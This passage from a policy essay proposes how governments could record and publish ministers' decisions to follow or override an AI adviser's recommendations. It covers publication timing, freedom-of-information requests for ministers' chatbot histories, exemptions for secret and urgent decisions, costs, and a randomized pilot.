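The minister has to write only the reason and the last field, and check the field before it. Analysts and software can fill in the rest. The last field makes the reason binding to some extent, because if the bids come in at £240 million, the minister's argument no longer supports the barrier. With only 40 decisions a year, the ministry has time to fill in the same record when the minister follows the advice.

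Prisons need a shorter record. Fleming and Broaddus, in *When AI informs the decision* (2026), propose a note with four fields: what the tool recommended, what the officer decided, which fact explains the difference, and who countersigned. The officer should be able to complete it within two minutes. In their example, the tool rates a new prisoner low-risk, but the officer chooses restrictive housing because of an unresolved incident three weeks earlier and signs of agitation. The note has no field for the question put to the tool because a prison risk tool usually works from set inputs. Ministers have no shift supervisor to countersign their decisions, but a permanent secretary who objects to the spending involved can already insist on a written order.

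Fleming and Broaddus run a firm that helps justice agencies document decisions, and their 400-bed jail is a composite of several real ones, so it illustrates the problems but doesn't measure them. Two of its officers write little more than "gut feeling" in their notes because another jail once used a similar form to build a disciplinary case against a colleague. Their notes improve within a week, after a supervisor explains that reviewers are looking for patterns and want well-reasoned overrides on file. A minister whose notes go to political rivals has a better reason to be vague, and no supervisor can offer the minister the same reassurance.

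### Who reads the record, and when

Immediate publication would put the most pressure on a minister to have a good reason, but it can also cost the government money. The Thames scheme needed land from individual owners, through negotiation or compulsory purchase. If an AI's estimate of what the government might pay had been published, those owners could have used it to seek a higher price.

Publishing the log right away could also make ministers ask worse questions. A minister who may refuse a flood barrier ought to ask how many people might die in a flood. If the log comes out the next morning, the headline will be that the minister asked a computer how many deaths would be acceptable, so the minister will probably ask something blander. Governments that publish Cabinet papers worry about a related effect on the advice itself. The Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Proactive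 release of Cabinet Material* requires that publication not undermine the quality of the advice, but with an AI adviser, publication would mostly harm the questions.

Delayed publication gives ministers some privacy, but governments often miss their own deadlines. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet requires ministries to publish Cabinet papers within 30 business days of the final decision unless there is a good reason not to. According to the Public Service Commission's *Proactive release of Cabinet papers July to December 2023*, ministries met the deadline for 177 of the 257 papers they released, or 69%. In the environment portfolio, they had approved 34 papers for release but published 13, four of them on time. Some of the unpublished papers weren't due yet, and others may have had a legitimate reason for delay.

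Published papers can also be hard to find. The McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, complains in a letter to the country's ombudsman, *System for recording Cabinet and Cabinet Committee papers* (2025), that papers often have no date and that it is sometimes unclear which ministry holds them. In the year to June 2024, ministries published 563 papers but did not publish another 361 that Cabinet had approved for release. The institute wants a central register, which would suit override records too.

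Under confidential review, auditors or a parliamentary committee read everything, and none of it is made public. This lets officials ask frank questions, but it fails if the reviewers are too busy, and voters would have to trust the reviewers' conclusions.

It would probably be best for the ministry to publish the short record, without commercially sensitive figures, on the day it announces the decision, and to send the full log of questions to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The log would become public two years later. Defra already sends the audit office its summaries of major projects. The law should fix the dates, because summaries can come late. The published summary for the Thames scheme is dated March 2022, nine months after the Treasury approved that stage.

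### What freedom of information reveals

Britain already has a patchy form of disclosure. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, freedom of information law covers public staff's work prompts and the answers they get. If the tool keeps old conversations, the public body has to search them, and it should move official material into its own records.

The best-known test came in January 2025, when somebody requested the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it in February, according to its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that the department objected to releasing personal exchanges. New Scientist then requested only exchanges made "in an official capacity" and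 received them.

Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT gave him ten reasons, including a lack of government support. He also asked for definitions of words such as "antimatter" and advice on which podcasts to appear on. None of this was improper, but City AM put the podcasts in its headline. He began the podcast question by stating his office, which officials should leave out of policy questions. The government said that ChatGPT was no substitute for his officials' advice.

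Tech.eu reported that a request made in April 2026 yielded nothing to release, because neither Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. The Scottish Government has given the same reply about its own ministers. The coverage of Kyle's questions may have discouraged ministers from using chatbots, though nobody has shown that it did.

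Both Kendall and Narayan use AI outside their ministerial work. Narayan had reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. According to The House's *We work for the AI minister*, his parliamentary staff use AI to draft video scripts and analyse hundreds of comments from constituents. Both learn things as ministers, MPs and private citizens, but the official reply covers only their ministerial role. The reply can therefore be accurate even if a chatbot shapes a minister's thinking about a policy.

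The same gap would let a minister escape a consultation rule. Eagle (2026) confirms in a written answer to Parliament, *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, that Defra bans the consumer versions of chatbots for official business and blocks the Chinese model DeepSeek on its network. But a ministry can't see what a minister types at home. The rule should therefore treat any question about the barrier as official business, whichever phone or account the minister uses. The record's field for other AI advice helps a little, because a minister who consulted a chatbot and left the field blank would have made a false statement, which is riskier than not mentioning the chat in a record without that field. Some ministers would take the risk anyway. But with analysts writing the official question, a private chat would be more like asking a friend than rigging the advice.

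### Secret and urgent decisions

If a decision involves military plans or intelligence, the ministry can't publish the record, and it may need to put the question to a separate system. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could read these records in private. The ministry should still publish how many there were, so that people notice if the number jumps from two to 20. Making all the advice confidential, as the Emirati cabinet does, would be much simpler, but it would also remove the public check on ordinary decisions.

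Councils can already start urgent coastal works without waiting for the Environment Agency's formal approval, but they must get it as soon as possible if they want a grant. Similarly, a minister could close a failing barrier at midnight and consult the adviser within ten days. The analysts would give the adviser only the information available that night, so that it would not have the benefit of hindsight. Since an AI can answer in minutes, most urgent decisions would leave time to ask it but not to fill in the form. A ministry could get around the rule by calling every decision urgent, so the number of exemptions should be published as well.

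### What it would cost

If each record took an analyst three days, 40 decisions would take 120 days, a little over half a working year. Each decision would need about 160 runs, 20 for the question and 140 to test the documents. At £2 a run, which is a guess, the year's computing would cost about £13,000. This is negligible next to the £104 million that a single scheme needed to reach its final business case. Ministers' time and legal challenges are bigger risks. A law creating the rule could limit both by stopping judges from striking down a decision because of a badly written record.

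### A pilot that could start now

Defra could test the adviser before any minister uses it. Tennison (2026) explains in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that public bodies struggle to evaluate language models because they lack sets of questions with good answers. Post-implementation reviews could fill some of that gap. Analysts would give the adviser the evidence ministers had when they made a regulation, save its forecast of what would happen next, and compare the forecast with the review. They would have to do this before publishing each review, because published reviews may already be in the model's training data.

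The live pilot would run for a year and cover about 40 decisions. Analysts would ask the adviser about every decision. For a randomly chosen half, the minister would see the advice before deciding. For the other half, the analysts would seal the advice until the minister had decided. The ministry would record each decision along with five forecasts that could be checked within months, such as the price of steel or the date of planning permission, producing 200 scored forecasts in total. Tennison's panel could advise on the design, but it isn't a governance body and can't vouch for the results, so the National Audit Office or a university should judge them.

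Forty decisions are too few to show whether the advice made policy better. They can show whether the rule is workable, and the ministry should publish its targets before it starts. These are a reasonable first guess:

| Measure | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records complete on the day of the decision | At least 36 of 40 | Fewer than 30 |
| Decisions that ministers exempt as urgent or secret | 4 or fewer | More than 10 |
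| Decisions where at least 8 runs in 10 agree under both wordings | At least 30 | Fewer than 20 |
| Accuracy of the 200 forecasts | At least as good as the ministry's analysts | Clearly worse |
| Reasons that outside reviewers find specific enough to check | At least three-quarters | Fewer than half |
| Questions about the worst case | As common after the first records come out as before | Half as common |
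| Analysts' time for each decision | Three days or less | More than ten days |

No particular number of overrides is right, so the ministry should separately compare how often ministers depart from advice they have seen and from advice kept sealed from them. Suppose their decisions differ from the sealed advice in eight cases out of 20, but from the advice they have seen in only one out of 20. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, so seeing the advice, or having to explain an override, would be changing what they do. That might be an improvement if the adviser had beaten the analysts on the forecasts. If it had done worse, the ministry should drop the duty to explain overrides and leave consulting the adviser optional.
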